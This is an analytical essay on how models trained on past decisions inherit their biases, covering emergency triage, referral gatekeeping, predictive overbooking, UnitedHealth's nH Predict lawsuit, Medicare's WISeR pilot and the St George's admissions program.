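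Three emergency departments in one health system introduced the tool between 2021 and 2023. *Enhancing Emergency Department Triage Equity With Artificial Intelligence* (Hinson, Levin and colleagues, 2025) examined its effects on different groups. AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certifications, reports that the share of high-severity cases triage correctly identified rose by 7.7 percentage points for Black patients and 2.4 points for White patients. The share had been lower for Black patients, so the gap narrowed by about five points.

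This suggests that a model trained on a hospital's past decisions can reduce a disparity in its triage. One plausible reason is that the tool learns from later events instead of the nurses' levels, and doctors know more about a patient by the time they decide on surgery or intensive care. However, a before-and-after comparison can't rule out that other changes at the hospitals reduced the disparity. Three of the seven researchers, including Hinson and Levin, had positions at Beckman Coulter, the diagnostics company behind the tool. Any measure of severity based on intensive care or surgery also leaves out patients who needed that care but didn't get it.

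The tool also made the departments more efficient. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* compares the 180 days before and after its introduction at each site. The share of patients at levels 4 and 5 rose from 23.9% to 35.4%, and the median visit became 19 minutes shorter. The departments saw 9.6% more patients, and their revenue rose by $15.4 million. The paper estimates that this added $12.6 million to their operating margin if most costs are fixed, but only $0.9 million if every visit costs the same.

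A hospital can therefore have a financial reason to want more patients at the lower triage levels. Assigning more patients to those levels benefits everyone if they really are simple cases, since they get treated faster and free up space. To find out, the hospital has to check how many patients in each group turn out to be seriously ill after being assigned to those levels.

### An audit of conditions not to be missed

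Obermeyer and colleagues describe such a check on the Emergency Severity Index itself, at a large academic medical centre that worried resource use might be a biased stand-in for urgency. The researchers asked emergency doctors and experienced nurses to list the urgent conditions they wouldn't want to miss. A team of doctors and data scientists then translated the list into diagnoses, laboratory tests and outcomes they could find in the records. They found that the index was much better at catching critical conditions in White patients than in Black patients.

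The audit focused on missed cases more than false alarms because a rapid first assessment uses few resources. If the patient is well enough to wait, the medical team can move on to someone else. A false alarm therefore wastes less than it does when selecting patients for a care-management programme. This reasoning is less convincing in a crowded department, where too many false alarms can delay care for urgent patients. Sax and colleagues warn that efforts to reduce undertriage may increase overtriage, which already affected more than a quarter of visits at Kaiser.

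The playbook gives no figures for the audit, not even the number of patients, so readers can't judge the size of the gap or whether chance could explain it. It also doesn't name the hospital or list the conditions.

The playbook also doesn't separate the effect of the resource forecast from that of the nurses' judgment. A hospital would need to know the effect of each before choosing a remedy, because dropping the forecast wouldn't help if nurses were failing to recognise heart attacks in Black patients, and training nurses wouldn't correct a biased forecast. When the playbook came out in 2021, the researchers were still preparing to build a replacement algorithm.

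## What do models learn from referral, scheduling and discharge records?

Outside the emergency department, patients usually reach a specialist through a letter from a family doctor. Staff at the specialist's clinic decide whether to accept each patient, often without meeting them. Clinics then schedule the patients they accept, and hospitals decide when to discharge patients and where to send them. Developers also train models on records of these decisions, often to make better use of staff and beds.

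### How clinics accept and refuse referrals

*Bespoke Large Language Models for Digital Triage Assistance in Mental Health Care* (Taylor, Kormilitzin and colleagues, 2024) reports that England's specialist mental health services received between 370,000 and 470,000 new referrals a month in 2023. A team can accept a patient for assessment, send the referral letter on to a more specialised team, such as one for eating disorders, or reject it. Teams reject letters that contain too little information or show no need for specialist care. Sometimes each team argues that the patient belongs with another, a problem known as "referral bouncing". These patients form a hidden waiting list, and some get worse until they need emergency help.

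Waiting lists can also affect which referrals are accepted. A team with a full list has a reason to read referral letters more strictly than one with free appointments, so a letter rejected in one town could be accepted in another.

*Do Digital Diagnostic Probabilities Predict CAMHS Referral Outcomes?* (Basheer, Holland and Sayal, 2026) examined referrals of 483 children to mental health services in eight NHS organisations. The services rejected 54.5% of the referrals. Each child had a standardised assessment that estimated the probability of various disorders, but a high probability did not make acceptance more likely. Services rejected 54% of the children with a probable emotional disorder and 79% of those with a probable behavioural disorder. Acceptance varied by site and rose with parents' ratings of how much the problems affected the child's life. The odds of acceptance were 2.3 times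 as high for children with an earlier referral. Acceptance did not differ significantly by sex, ethnicity or deprivation.

A model trained on these decisions could predict them more accurately by using which site received the letter and whether the child had an earlier referral. Neither is a good measure of how ill the child is. The differences between sites could come from staffing, local policy or other help available nearby, and the study can't separate these causes.

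### Three models trained on past decisions

Taylor and colleagues trained a language model to predict from a patient's notes which team had accepted the patient. They used 17,629 past referrals to five specialist teams in Oxfordshire and Buckinghamshire. The model predicted the right team for 98.1% of 4,272 other referrals.

This was an easier task than real triage. Teams for older adults supplied a disproportionate share of the cases, and the model could identify many of those from the patient's age. Each case file ran from referral to discharge, so the model's input may also have included notes that the accepting team wrote later. The researchers left refusals out of the training data because they feared that the model would "default to rejection" and repeat existing faults in the system. This was a sensible precaution, but it means the model can't be used to judge whether teams turned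 away the right people. The researchers did not check what happened to those patients.

Even the recorded acceptances depended partly on capacity. The official acceptance field was unreliable, so the researchers checked whether each referral was still open after 14 days. They assumed that a team with no notes in that time had not accepted the patient. An overloaded team that took three weeks to deal with a referral letter could therefore be counted as having refused it.

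*Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence for Gatekeeping in Referrals to Specialized Care* (Vergara, Oliveira and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained and tested on 45,039 referral decisions from the Brazilian state of Rio Grande do Sul. Physicians there, called gatekeepers, check referrals against written protocols and either authorise them or ask the family doctor for more information. The researchers used the gatekeepers' first decisions, both favourable and unfavourable, in five specialties chosen partly for their long waiting times.

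Two experienced physicians then agreed on the right decision for each of 1,750 referrals from a second centre. The model matched their decisions in 71.6% of cases, while the centre's own gatekeepers matched them in 52.2%.

The model learned from gatekeepers at one centre and outperformed those at another, who authorised referrals far more readily, so the result does not show that it outperformed the people it learned from. The table shows the share of referrals each authorised immediately. The figures for the second centre's gatekeepers and for the model are calculated from the published error rates.

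| Who decided | Share authorised |
|---|---|
| Gatekeepers at the first centre (training and test records) | 37% |
| Gatekeepers at the second centre | 74% |
| The model, on the second centre's referrals | 31% |
| The two physicians, on the same referrals | 33% |

A program that asked for more information about every referral would have matched the two physicians 67% of the time, so the model's 71.6% is a modest improvement. Much of the model's advantage over the local gatekeepers probably came from copying a stricter centre. The model authorised 54% of the referrals that the physicians would have authorised, while the gatekeepers authorised 90%.

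In this system, a request for more information delays care but doesn't refuse it. Vergara and colleagues suggest letting the model authorise some referrals immediately and leaving the rest to gatekeepers. This is a cautious way to use such a model because its mistakes would mostly cause unnecessary appointments, although these also make other patients wait longer. The study compared decisions about letters and did not track patients' outcomes.

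The label can also be the treatment that followed a referral. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Multistage machine learning model for automated referral triage in pain medicine*, used the records of 3,552 patients referred to the Mayo Clinic's pain department. Their model predicted which patients would have one of five advanced procedures. For example, 126 patients had a device implanted to stimulate the spinal cord. The model identified 87% of them, but only 13% of the patients it selected for this procedure had received the implant.

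Some of the other 87% may have been good candidates for the procedure whose doctors never offered it. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a record of a procedure may not show whether it was appropriate, because doctors' decisions and patients' preferences vary, but they did not follow up the patients who went without it to see whether any would have benefited.

### A later diagnosis as the label

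A clinic can avoid copying its past triage by training a model on what specialists later found. *Improving musculoskeletal care with AI enhanced triage through data driven screening* (Maarseveen, Glas and colleagues, 2025) did this with 8,044 letters to 12 Dutch rheumatology clinics. One of its models predicted rheumatoid arthritis, a disease that can permanently damage the joints if treatment starts late. Patients counted as cases only if they had a recorded diagnosis, a prescription for a drug that slows the disease and at least three months of follow-up.

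The model had an AUC of 0.78 on new letters from the two clinics that supplied its training data, and 0.74 at the other ten. Of the first 5% of patients the clinics saw, 13.1% had rheumatoid arthritis, compared with 45.9% of the 5% the model ranked highest. Overall, patients with the disease had not waited significantly less than other patients, so a model trained to copy the clinics' order would have learned little about who needed to be seen quickly.

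These percentages may overstate the practical benefit, because the median wait at the two main clinics was only about a week. The data also cover only patients whom a doctor referred and a specialist saw. If family doctors miss rheumatoid arthritis more often in some groups, this label omits those cases too.

### Agreement with past triage

Clinicians' triage decisions are a poor standard for judging a model. *Automating the triage of rheumatology outpatient referrals* (Roberts, 2026) cites a study in which specialists changed the urgency of almost half of referrals after seeing the patient. About one in six truly urgent patients had received too low a priority. Other research found that clinicians who read the same referral disagree about its priority roughly a third of the time.

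A test that scores models by their agreement with past triage decisions can rank the worse of two models higher. Suppose a clinic's records include 600 urgent patients, and its staff gave 100 of them too low a priority. A model that copies the staff perfectly will agree with them on all 600 patients and miss the same 100. A better model that correctly prioritises 60 of those 100, and otherwise copies the staff, will agree with them on only 540. The test would count its 60 improvements as errors.

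New expert judgments can correct careless mistakes, but the experts may apply the same resource rule as the clinic. Roberts asked 23 language models to triage 20 invented referrals, and the best matched a panel of four rheumatologists on 18. Both followed the principle of choosing the longest safe wait. One set of instructions told the models to "make patients wait as long as possible", provided that the delay was unlikely to kill them or harm a major organ, and to ignore pain and psychological effects. The match shows that the models could apply this rule much as the panel did. It doesn't show whether severe pain should move someone up the queue, but anyone who reads the instructions can see the rule and object to it.

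Few studies have tested models on referrals. Lim Fung, Abdalla and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic literature review and narrative synthesis*, searched five years of research up to February 2024 and found ten studies that met their criteria. An Australian model for eye referrals used 208 letters and agreed with senior nurses on 81% of urgent or non-urgent decisions. A model for ear, nose and throat referrals matched clinicians' earlier categories in 54% of cases. None of the ten studies examined whether performance differed between patient groups.

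Past decisions can also be an unstable target for prediction. In *Predicting Clinical Management Decisions from Referral Information in Child and Adolescent Psychiatry*, Güneysu and Benk Ayaz (2026) found that the extent to which their models continued to perform well in a later period varied markedly by type of decision. By then, the mix of referrals and the frequency of each decision had changed.

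There are good reasons to expect a referral model to inherit a clinic's priorities, but there is little evidence of how often this happens or how many patients it harms. To find out, researchers would need to follow the people whom clinics turned away. A new review may not answer these questions, because its protocol, *The use of artificial intelligence models for interpretation and triage*, makes agreement with each study's chosen standard the main measure and patient harm a secondary one.

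### Missed appointments and double-booking

Clinics lose time when patients miss appointments, so some give two people the same slot in the hope that one won't come. *Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI* explains that the most advanced scheduling systems use machine learning to predict how likely each patient is to come and then choose whom to double-book, a method called predictive overbooking.

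Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2019), in *Overbooked and Overlooked*, studied how this method affects Black patients. The usual schedule minimises a weighted sum:

cost = *a* × patients' waiting time + *b* × doctor's overtime + *c* × doctor's idle time

The weights set how much a minute of a patient's time counts relative to a minute of the doctor's. The formula adds up everyone's waiting time, so the total is the same whether the waiting is shared out or falls on a few people.

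Suppose a clinic has three 20-minute slots and four patients. Two patients have a 90% chance of coming and two have a 60% chance. If the clinic puts the two reliable patients in the same slot, both will come 81% of the time. If it pairs a reliable patient with a less reliable one, both will come 54% of the time, and if it pairs the two less reliable patients, 36%. Pairing the two less reliable patients causes the fewest clashes, so the program double-books them.

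A patient from the 60% group who comes has a 60% chance of finding the other patient there too. When that happens, one of them has to wait 20 minutes, so patients from this group who come wait an extra six minutes on average. If the shared slot is the last of the day, the other two patients don't wait at all, and the only people who wait are those who kept their appointments but resemble people who didn't.

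If one racial group misses more appointments, the program will put more patients from that group in shared slots. In *No-Show Rates in a Cardiology Clinic During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a study at a hospital that serves many low-income patients, Black patients missed 33.0% of visits and White patients missed 24.4%. Patients on Medicaid missed 33.5%, while those with Blue Cross, a private insurer, missed 18.9%. INFORMS's *New Research Shows How to Overcome Racial Bias in Healthcare Systems* (2021), a press release about the scheduling research, reports that Black patients can wait 30% longer than others.

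In their playbook, Obermeyer and colleagues also point out a problem with the label. A clinic would like to know who will choose not to come, but its records show only who didn't come. Someone who forgot gets the same label as someone whose bus was late or whose employer refused time off. A clinic could use the same prediction to decide whom to offer a lift or a more convenient time, which would reduce missed visits without making anyone wait. Double-booking might increase missed visits if long waits discourage people from coming back.

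The predictions can also be weak. *External Validation of an EHR-Based Model for Risk of Patient No-Show* tested one model on 92,457 primary-care patients and found an AUC of only 0.58. Its predictions were too extreme, so patients with high scores missed fewer visits than predicted. A clinic that relied on such scores would double-book many people who were going to come.

Samorani and colleagues made reducing racial disparity in waiting time an explicit goal of the schedule and tested this on simulated and real data. According to the summary in The Living Library's *Overbooked and Overlooked*, the change eliminated the disparity with no significant increase in scheduling cost compared with ordinary predictive overbooking. In the small example, by contrast, the fairer pairings caused more clashes. One plausible explanation is that a full clinic day allows many different schedules with almost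 the same total cost. The usual program isn't designed to pick the fairer ones, so a large part of the disparity may bring the clinic hardly any benefit.

### Early discharge at the University of Chicago

The University of Chicago's hospital system planned to use a model to predict which patients could go home early. Case managers, who help arrange what patients need when they leave, would see those patients first to free beds sooner. Postcodes helped predict how long people stayed, and patients from better-off areas tended to leave earlier. Using postcodes would therefore have directed more of the case managers' help to people who were already better off.

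Patients from poorer areas might stay longer because they are sicker when they arrive, or because nobody can collect them or look after them at home. A case manager can do little about how sick they are on arrival but a lot about the lack of help. Past length of stay reflects the combined effect of both.

The plan could also have been inefficient. In an invented example, a patient from a wealthy area has an 80% chance of leaving within two days, and a case manager would raise it to 85%. A patient from a poor area has a 40% chance, which a case manager would raise to 65%. The model ranks the first patient higher, although the case manager would make five times as much difference to the second. To free the most beds, the hospital needs to predict this difference:

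P(leaves early | *x*, with help) − P(leaves early | *x*, without help)

The effect of a case manager's help is harder to estimate than length of stay, because each past patient either had the help or didn't, and the records can't show what would have happened otherwise. If case managers used to choose the easiest cases, simply comparing patients who had help with those who didn't would make the help look more effective than it was. A small trial that assigned case managers at random would give a better estimate.

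Leaving out postcodes would not fully solve the problem, because insurance type and other inputs can partly reveal where someone lives. A forecast of early discharge, like a cost forecast, is useful for planning but a poor way to decide who gets help.

### Mobility scores and help at home

Hospitals also decide whether a patient can go straight home or needs a rehabilitation centre or nursing home first. Many use a short form called "6-Clicks", on which staff rate how much difficulty a patient has, or how much help they need, with six everyday activities, such as getting out of a chair or climbing a few steps. This simple scoring system doesn't need machine learning, but it can have the same mismatch between its ideal and actual targets.

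The hospital uses the form to judge whether a patient can manage at home, but the form measures physical ability. Suppose two patients get the same score after a hip operation. One lives on the ground floor with a partner who can cook and help with washing. The other lives alone up two flights of stairs and can't afford a carer. The score may be accurate for both, but going home would be much riskier for the second. Obermeyer and colleagues rate this use of the form as at high risk of bias, because the same physical limitation has a larger effect on people who lack income. They give no figures for how often it leads to a bad discharge.

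Training a model on where hospitals sent similar patients before would not necessarily help decide where to discharge new ones, because those decisions also depended on which centres had free places and how long a stay the insurer would cover. A hospital could instead record whether each patient has stairs at home and someone to help, then check how often people with the same mobility score fall or return to hospital. If those who live alone do worse, the score alone is not enough to decide where patients should go.

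## How do payment priorities enter insurers' coverage tools?

After a serious illness or injury, many older Americans go from the hospital to a skilled nursing facility for daily nursing or rehabilitation. Their insurer decides how long to pay for the stay. UnitedHealth Group uses a forecasting tool called nH Predict when it reviews these stays for members of its Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to traditional Medicare. In November 2023, patients' families sued the company, alleging that it relied on the tool to cut off care their relatives still needed. UnitedHealth denies this, and no court has decided who is right.

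### How nH Predict fits into a coverage decision

The tool belongs to naviHealth, which began reviewing nursing-facility stays for UnitedHealth in July 2019 and became part of UnitedHealth Group in 2020. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes how the reviews work. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, follow patients through their stays. They can approve more coverage but can't refuse it. If a coordinator isn't sure a patient still qualifies, the case goes to one of about 122 medical directors, who are physicians and can refuse coverage.

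The tool forecasts how long a patient will stay, how much their abilities will improve, how much therapy they will get, what help they will need afterwards and how likely they are to return to hospital. Coordinators use the forecasts to plan the patient's discharge, for example by arranging home care, and to help choose the date of the next review. At that review, they either extend coverage or refer the case to a medical director.

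The plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that the tool compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with those of similar people in a database of six million patients, a figure it attributes to STAT, a medical news outlet. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies the whole paragraph containing that figure, without specifying what is wrong. But the company agrees in its memorandum that the tool anticipates a patient's discharge "based on past experience". The two sides disagree more about how staff use the forecasts than about how the tool makes them.

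### The claims and the company's reply

The case takes its name from Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle in 2022, at age 91. Potter (2026) reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm, covered about 19 days of his rehabilitation. His family then paid for nearly a year of care, until he died. Potter is a long-standing critic of health insurers, but the company accepts that Lokken had these fractures and that it didn't cover his care after its denial.

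The plaintiffs allege that the company used the tool in place of doctors and disciplined or fired staff who deviated from its forecasts. UnitedHealth replies that only medical directors deny coverage, and that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on the tool. It adds that Congress created Medicare Advantage partly to control costs, and that reviewing whether care is necessary is an accepted way to do so.

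Both accounts could be partly true. A medical director may never look at the forecast, but it can still help determine when the case reaches them. If a coordinator schedules reviews on days 12 and 16, the patient could lose coverage at either one, while a patient first reviewed on day 20 would stay covered at least until then.

### Past stays as training data

A forecast of this kind could favour the insurer because it is based on records that include stays payers had already cut short. Suppose that every patient with a certain injury needs 24 days, but payers stopped covering half of them after 14 days and those patients went home. The average recorded stay is 19 days, and a model that fits the records well will predict 19. If the insurer then stops paying at 19 days, few later records will show longer stays, and the next model's training data will contain little evidence that anyone needed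 them.

This is only a hypothesis about nH Predict. The plaintiffs allege that naviHealth built its database over years of working with care providers, so payers' decisions probably affected some of the stays in it. But there is no public measure of how many stays those decisions shortened, or by how much. The data could also be biased toward longer stays, because a facility paid by the day has a reason to keep patients longer than they need.

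### Days of care or recovery

The choice of what to predict is the best documented of the possible routes, since UnitedHealth itself lists length of stay among the tool's forecasts. Medicare covers a nursing-facility stay if, among other conditions, the patient needs skilled care every day and can't practically get it anywhere else. A tool used for coverage decisions should therefore ideally predict when that need ends. But the recorded length of stay depends on when the patient left, and patients may also leave because their money ran out or they went back to hospital.

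Even perfect records would not make the forecast a fair limit on coverage. If the median stay for patients like Lokken is 17 days, half of them stay at least that long. An insurer that stopped paying for everyone on day 17 would cut short many stays that were typical of the data.

The tool also forecasts how much a patient will improve, so its developers took recovery into account. The plaintiffs, again citing STAT, allege that the tool's creator designed it to save insurers money on care after a hospital stay. UnitedHealth also denies this.

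### The 1% target

Management rules can also turn an unbiased forecast into a limit. According to Potter, internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the days the tool projected, and staff who missed it risked discipline. The plaintiffs allege the same based on STAT's reporting, and UnitedHealth denies it. The reported documents give the allegation some support, but no court has tested the evidence.

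For a projected stay of 17 days, 1% is about four hours, which is too little to apply sensibly to one patient, so the target presumably applied to an average over many patients. That would leave a coordinator some freedom, but if one patient needed three extra days, other patients' stays would have to be shorter to compensate.

Such a rule would do the same harm if a doctor, rather than a machine-learning system, had made the forecasts. It can also make the forecasts self-fulfilling, because they look accurate when staff keep patients' stays close to the predicted length.

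The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) cites an October 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The increase is serious evidence that something changed in 2019, but it can't show that the model was responsible, because the insurer brought in new reviewers and new software at the same time.

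### The rulings and the 2026 disclosure order

On 13 February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the plaintiffs' claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he let two contract claims continue. UnitedHealthcare had told members in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, and the remaining claims concern whether it kept that promise. In June, Tunheim confirmed that these claims cover only breaches of the plan documents.

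The court can find out whether people or software made the decisions, but it won't rule on whether Lokken needed more care. The insurer could use a coverage model that is badly biased against patients without breaching this contract, as long as doctors really made the decisions.

UnitedHealth tried to narrow the early exchange of evidence to whether it had used the tool in place of physicians. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused, and on 9 March 2026 she ordered the company to hand over documents on:

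- how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve and whether they meant it to replace doctors' decisions
- the savings that UnitedHealth expected on care after hospital, and its purchase of naviHealth for that purpose
- how naviHealth evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about this care
- what the company's internal AI review board found when it examined the tool.

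She also ordered policy and training documents going back to January 2017, which should let the plaintiffs compare the insurer's practices before and after it adopted the tool. But the company doesn't have to produce the tool's data, rules, source code or medical guidelines, because she was not persuaded that they were relevant to a contract claim. The documents could show whether the 1% target existed and why the developers chose to predict days, but without the data, the plaintiffs can't check whether payers had already shortened the stays that the model learned from.

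In the latest dispute, the plaintiffs argue in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) that members paid too much for their plans because they didn't get the reviews they had been promised. UnitedHealth wants to use the filed-rate doctrine, under which courts generally don't award damages over prices filed with a regulator. On 1 September, Elkins (2026), in *Minute Entry*, allowed it to add this defence and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their expert witnesses. When UnitedHealth filed its answer three days after that ruling, the court had not decided whether the case could proceed as a class action for all affected members.

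### Why a 90% reversal rate is not a 90% error rate

The most widely repeated claim about nH Predict is that it has a 90% error rate. The plaintiffs base this on their belief that patients win over 90% of their appeals against denials. They also say that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If both figures were right, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals, of which about 180 would succeed, and nobody would review the other 99,800 denials.

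Let *a* be the share of denials that patients appeal, *r* the share of appeals they win and *q* the share of unappealed denials that were wrong. If every reversal corrects an error, and every failed appeal confirms a correct denial, the share of all denials that were wrong is

error rate = *ar* + (1 − *a*)*q*

The records show *a* and *r* but not *q*, which could be anything from 0 to 1. This is the selective labels problem again, because only patients who appeal find out whether the insurer was wrong.

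The plaintiffs' figures are also weakly supported. Their 0.2% comes from a study of Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, which are a different kind of insurance. A parallel suit against Humana over the same tool, *Class Action Complaint* (2023), repeats the number. UnitedHealth says that the 90% appears to come from data on the whole Medicare Advantage market, not on its own plans. Potter, who gives better figures for that market, reports that insurers denied 3.2 million requests for prior authorisation (approval before treatment) in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of these denials and won more than 80% of the appeals.

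| Figures used | Denials appealed | Appeals won | Lowest possible error rate | Highest possible error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plaintiffs' | 0.2% | 90% | 0.18% | 99.98% |
| Medicare Advantage, 2023 | 12% | 80% | about 10% | about 98% |

The plaintiffs' figures are almost no use for estimating the overall error rate. The market figures at least show that insurers eventually reversed about one denial in ten, or roughly 300,000 in a year. The true error rate is probably higher, since some people with good cases are too ill to appeal or don't know they can. The rate is probably below 80%, though, because people with strong cases have more reason to appeal.

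A reversal doesn't always mean the first decision was unreasonable. A doctor may have sent in a missing test result, or the patient may have got worse. These figures also don't measure how accurate nH Predict is, because a denial that follows a forecast can be wrong even if the forecast is right about when patients usually leave.

Reversal rates are still useful for comparisons. If patients won a larger share of their appeals after an insurer adopted a tool, while the share who appealed stayed the same, the insurer had probably become less careful about denying claims. To estimate *q*, independent doctors could review a random sample of the denials that nobody appealed. Without such a sample, an insurer that trained a model on its past decisions would count every unappealed denial as correct, and the model would learn to repeat those denials.

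### Cigna's PxDx

Some automated denials involve no inherited priority. Cigna, another large insurer, is fighting a lawsuit over a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". The system checks whether the diagnosis on a claim is on the list Cigna accepts for that procedure. If it isn't, the claim goes to a doctor for denial. According to Potter, the plaintiffs allege that Cigna's doctors signed off these denials in batches, at about one a second. Georgetown Law, which tracks health litigation, dates the case to July 2023.

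People wrote the list, so PxDx was not trained on past decisions. It can still put saving money ahead of patients' needs, for instance if the list leaves out a diagnosis for which an expensive test is useful. But anyone who obtains the list can find the missing diagnosis and ask who left it out. To find a similar problem in a model like nH Predict, a critic would need the training records and some independent evidence of how long patients needed care. Both lawsuits allege that doctors approved denials without proper review, which can happen with either kind of system.

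### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare has rarely required approval before treatment. On 1 January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, started a pilot that changed this for patients in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, covers services such as nerve stimulation, steroid injections and some back surgery. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) describes these services as low-value care that may still benefit some patients.

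Six private technology companies review the requests. Hanson explains in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* that the companies can earn a share of the savings when a request doesn't lead to a paid claim. A clinician has to review every denial, and a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal.

The penalty works only if patients appeal. If they appealed as often and as successfully as Medicare Advantage members do, a company would still keep its payment for about nine in ten denials. The payment rule therefore gives companies a direct financial reason to deny doubtful requests, whatever their software learned from old records.

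In *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?*, Yaver (2026) explains that the companies use AI to assess whether a treatment is clinically appropriate and meets Medicare's coverage rules. A tool that only checks requests against written rules would resemble PxDx, while one trained on earlier approvals and denials could inherit the priorities behind them. It isn't clear which kind the companies use. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued CMS for records in March and gave the lack of public knowledge about the AI as one reason (EFF, 2026).

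The lawsuit has since led CMS to release about 1,000 pages of records on the pilot, including contracts, internal status reports and complaints from doctors and hospitals. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) finds widespread delays and denials in these records, along with reports of harm to patients. Cohen works for the group that sued, but CMS's own letters, released on 27 October, show that between January and March it challenged four of the six companies over backlogs, missing paperwork or questionable patterns of denials.

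These problems don't establish that a model was biased. An understaffed company can have a backlog with any software, and a complaint file can't show how often patients were harmed.

A study by Neprash and Barnett, published in *JAMA* in October, measured the pilot's effect on the amount of care. Levin-Scherz reports that over the first six months, steroid injections into the spine fell by about 15% compared with other states, and other targeted services by about 20%. Services outside the pilot didn't change significantly. The data included patients who weren't on Medicare, so the fall among Medicare patients may have been larger. The study counted procedures, but it doesn't show whether the patients who went without them were better or worse off, or how much of the fall came from the AI rather than the extra paperwork.

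Senate Democrats tried to end Medicare's prior authorization pilot in July, but the vote failed along party lines, so the pilot continues (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*).

### Rules for automated coverage decisions

Medicare already has rules on how private plans may use such tools. An April 2023 regulation requires Medicare Advantage plans to follow traditional Medicare's coverage criteria and to have a doctor or other suitable professional review any denial on medical grounds. In guidance from February 2024, CMS told the plans that they may use an algorithm to predict how long a patient will need care after leaving the hospital, but they may not stop paying based on that prediction alone and must consider the patient's own condition.

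This guidance forbids the most direct way of using a forecast as a limit. Under it, an insurer can still use the forecast to decide when to review a patient, and it doesn't require the insurer to check whether past payment decisions shortened the stays in its data.

Several states have passed similar laws for the insurers they regulate. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed professional to make any decision to deny, delay or change care on medical grounds. Insurers there also can't let software base its conclusions solely on data about groups of patients. Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas also restrict denials by software alone. These laws mostly don't protect members of Medicare Advantage plans, because federal law overrides state rules for those plans, as it did for most of the claims in the Lokken case. Congress was considering its own AI legislation in May 2026, according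 to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026).

Rules that require a human decision are easier to enforce than rules about training data, because an insurer can show who signed each denial. But a signature offers little protection if the doctor has only a second to read the claim, or if the employer judges staff by how closely they follow the software's forecast. Regulators would therefore also need to see review times, staff targets and the results of independent checks on denials that nobody appealed.

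## Does the same happen in admissions, hiring and welfare?

In 1982, St George's Hospital Medical School in London began screening all its applicants with a computer program. The program copied the past choices of the school's selectors and marked down women and people with non-European names. Universities, employers and welfare agencies now use statistical models for similar decisions. These models are often harder to check than medical ones, because nobody finds out how a rejected student or job applicant would have done.

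### St George's Hospital Medical School

St George's turned down about three-quarters of its applicants on their written applications alone. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, the vice-dean, Geoffrey Franglen, found this work slow and thought a program could do it more consistently. He studied how he and his colleagues chose applicants, and wrote rules to imitate their choices. In 1979 the selectors and the program both graded that year's applicants, and they agreed 90% to 95% of the time.

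The application form didn't ask about race, so the program inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth. It deducted up to 15 points for a non-European name and an average of three for being a woman.

Joe Collier, a senior lecturer, discovered this in November 1986 when he walked past an office where an administrator was using the program. In *A racist episode a necessary reminder* (Collier, 2020), he recalls asking the administrator to enter one applicant as a white man and then as a non-white woman. The score rose from 19 to 37. A high score was bad, so the school would have interviewed the man and rejected the woman. This was a swapped-identity test, which gives a model the same case twice with only personal attributes changed. The 18-point difference matches the two penalties added together.

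Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, reported the school to the Commission for Racial Equality. On 25 February 1988, the commission published its finding that the school was guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. The school accepted that the allegations were proven and changed its procedures, according to a government answer in Hansard's *St. George's Medical School* (1988). *A Blot on the Profession*, a medical journal editorial from March 1988, reports that as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview because of their sex or race. The school later offered places to three people it had rejected.

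According to the editorial, the program was "not introducing new bias" but reflecting existing bias. The 1979 test could not have revealed this bias because it treated the selectors' choices as correct, just as some tests of referral models treat past triage as correct.

Franglen wrote the rules himself, so the program was not machine learning in the modern sense. Anyone who opened it could find the penalties, and some people did. The administrator raised concerns in 1984, but his manager told him to keep them confidential. When internal reviewers questioned the use of names and birthplaces, Franglen replied that the rules came from past admissions data and made little difference.

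The Commission also got evidence from the written rules that it could hardly have got from the selectors' private judgments. At St George's, 12% of students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School, which had no such finding against it. These percentages can't show which school treated applicants more fairly, since nobody had recorded applicants' race. The Commission therefore recommended adding a question about race to the national application form.

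### Adding a known bias to 1,112 applications

At St George's, nobody could compare the program's scores with unbiased ones. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, avoided this problem by adding the bias themselves. They took 1,112 real applications to a master's programme in public policy, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20, and treated those scores as the true ones. They then raised each man's score and lowered each woman's by a random amount that averaged *b* points, and varied *b* from 0 to 2.5.

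The applications were mostly text, including essays, CVs and recommendation letters. A language model turned each type of document into a text embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. The researchers gave about 1,000 of these numbers per applicant to an ordinary regression model, which learned to predict the altered scores. They left out gender and other demographic details.

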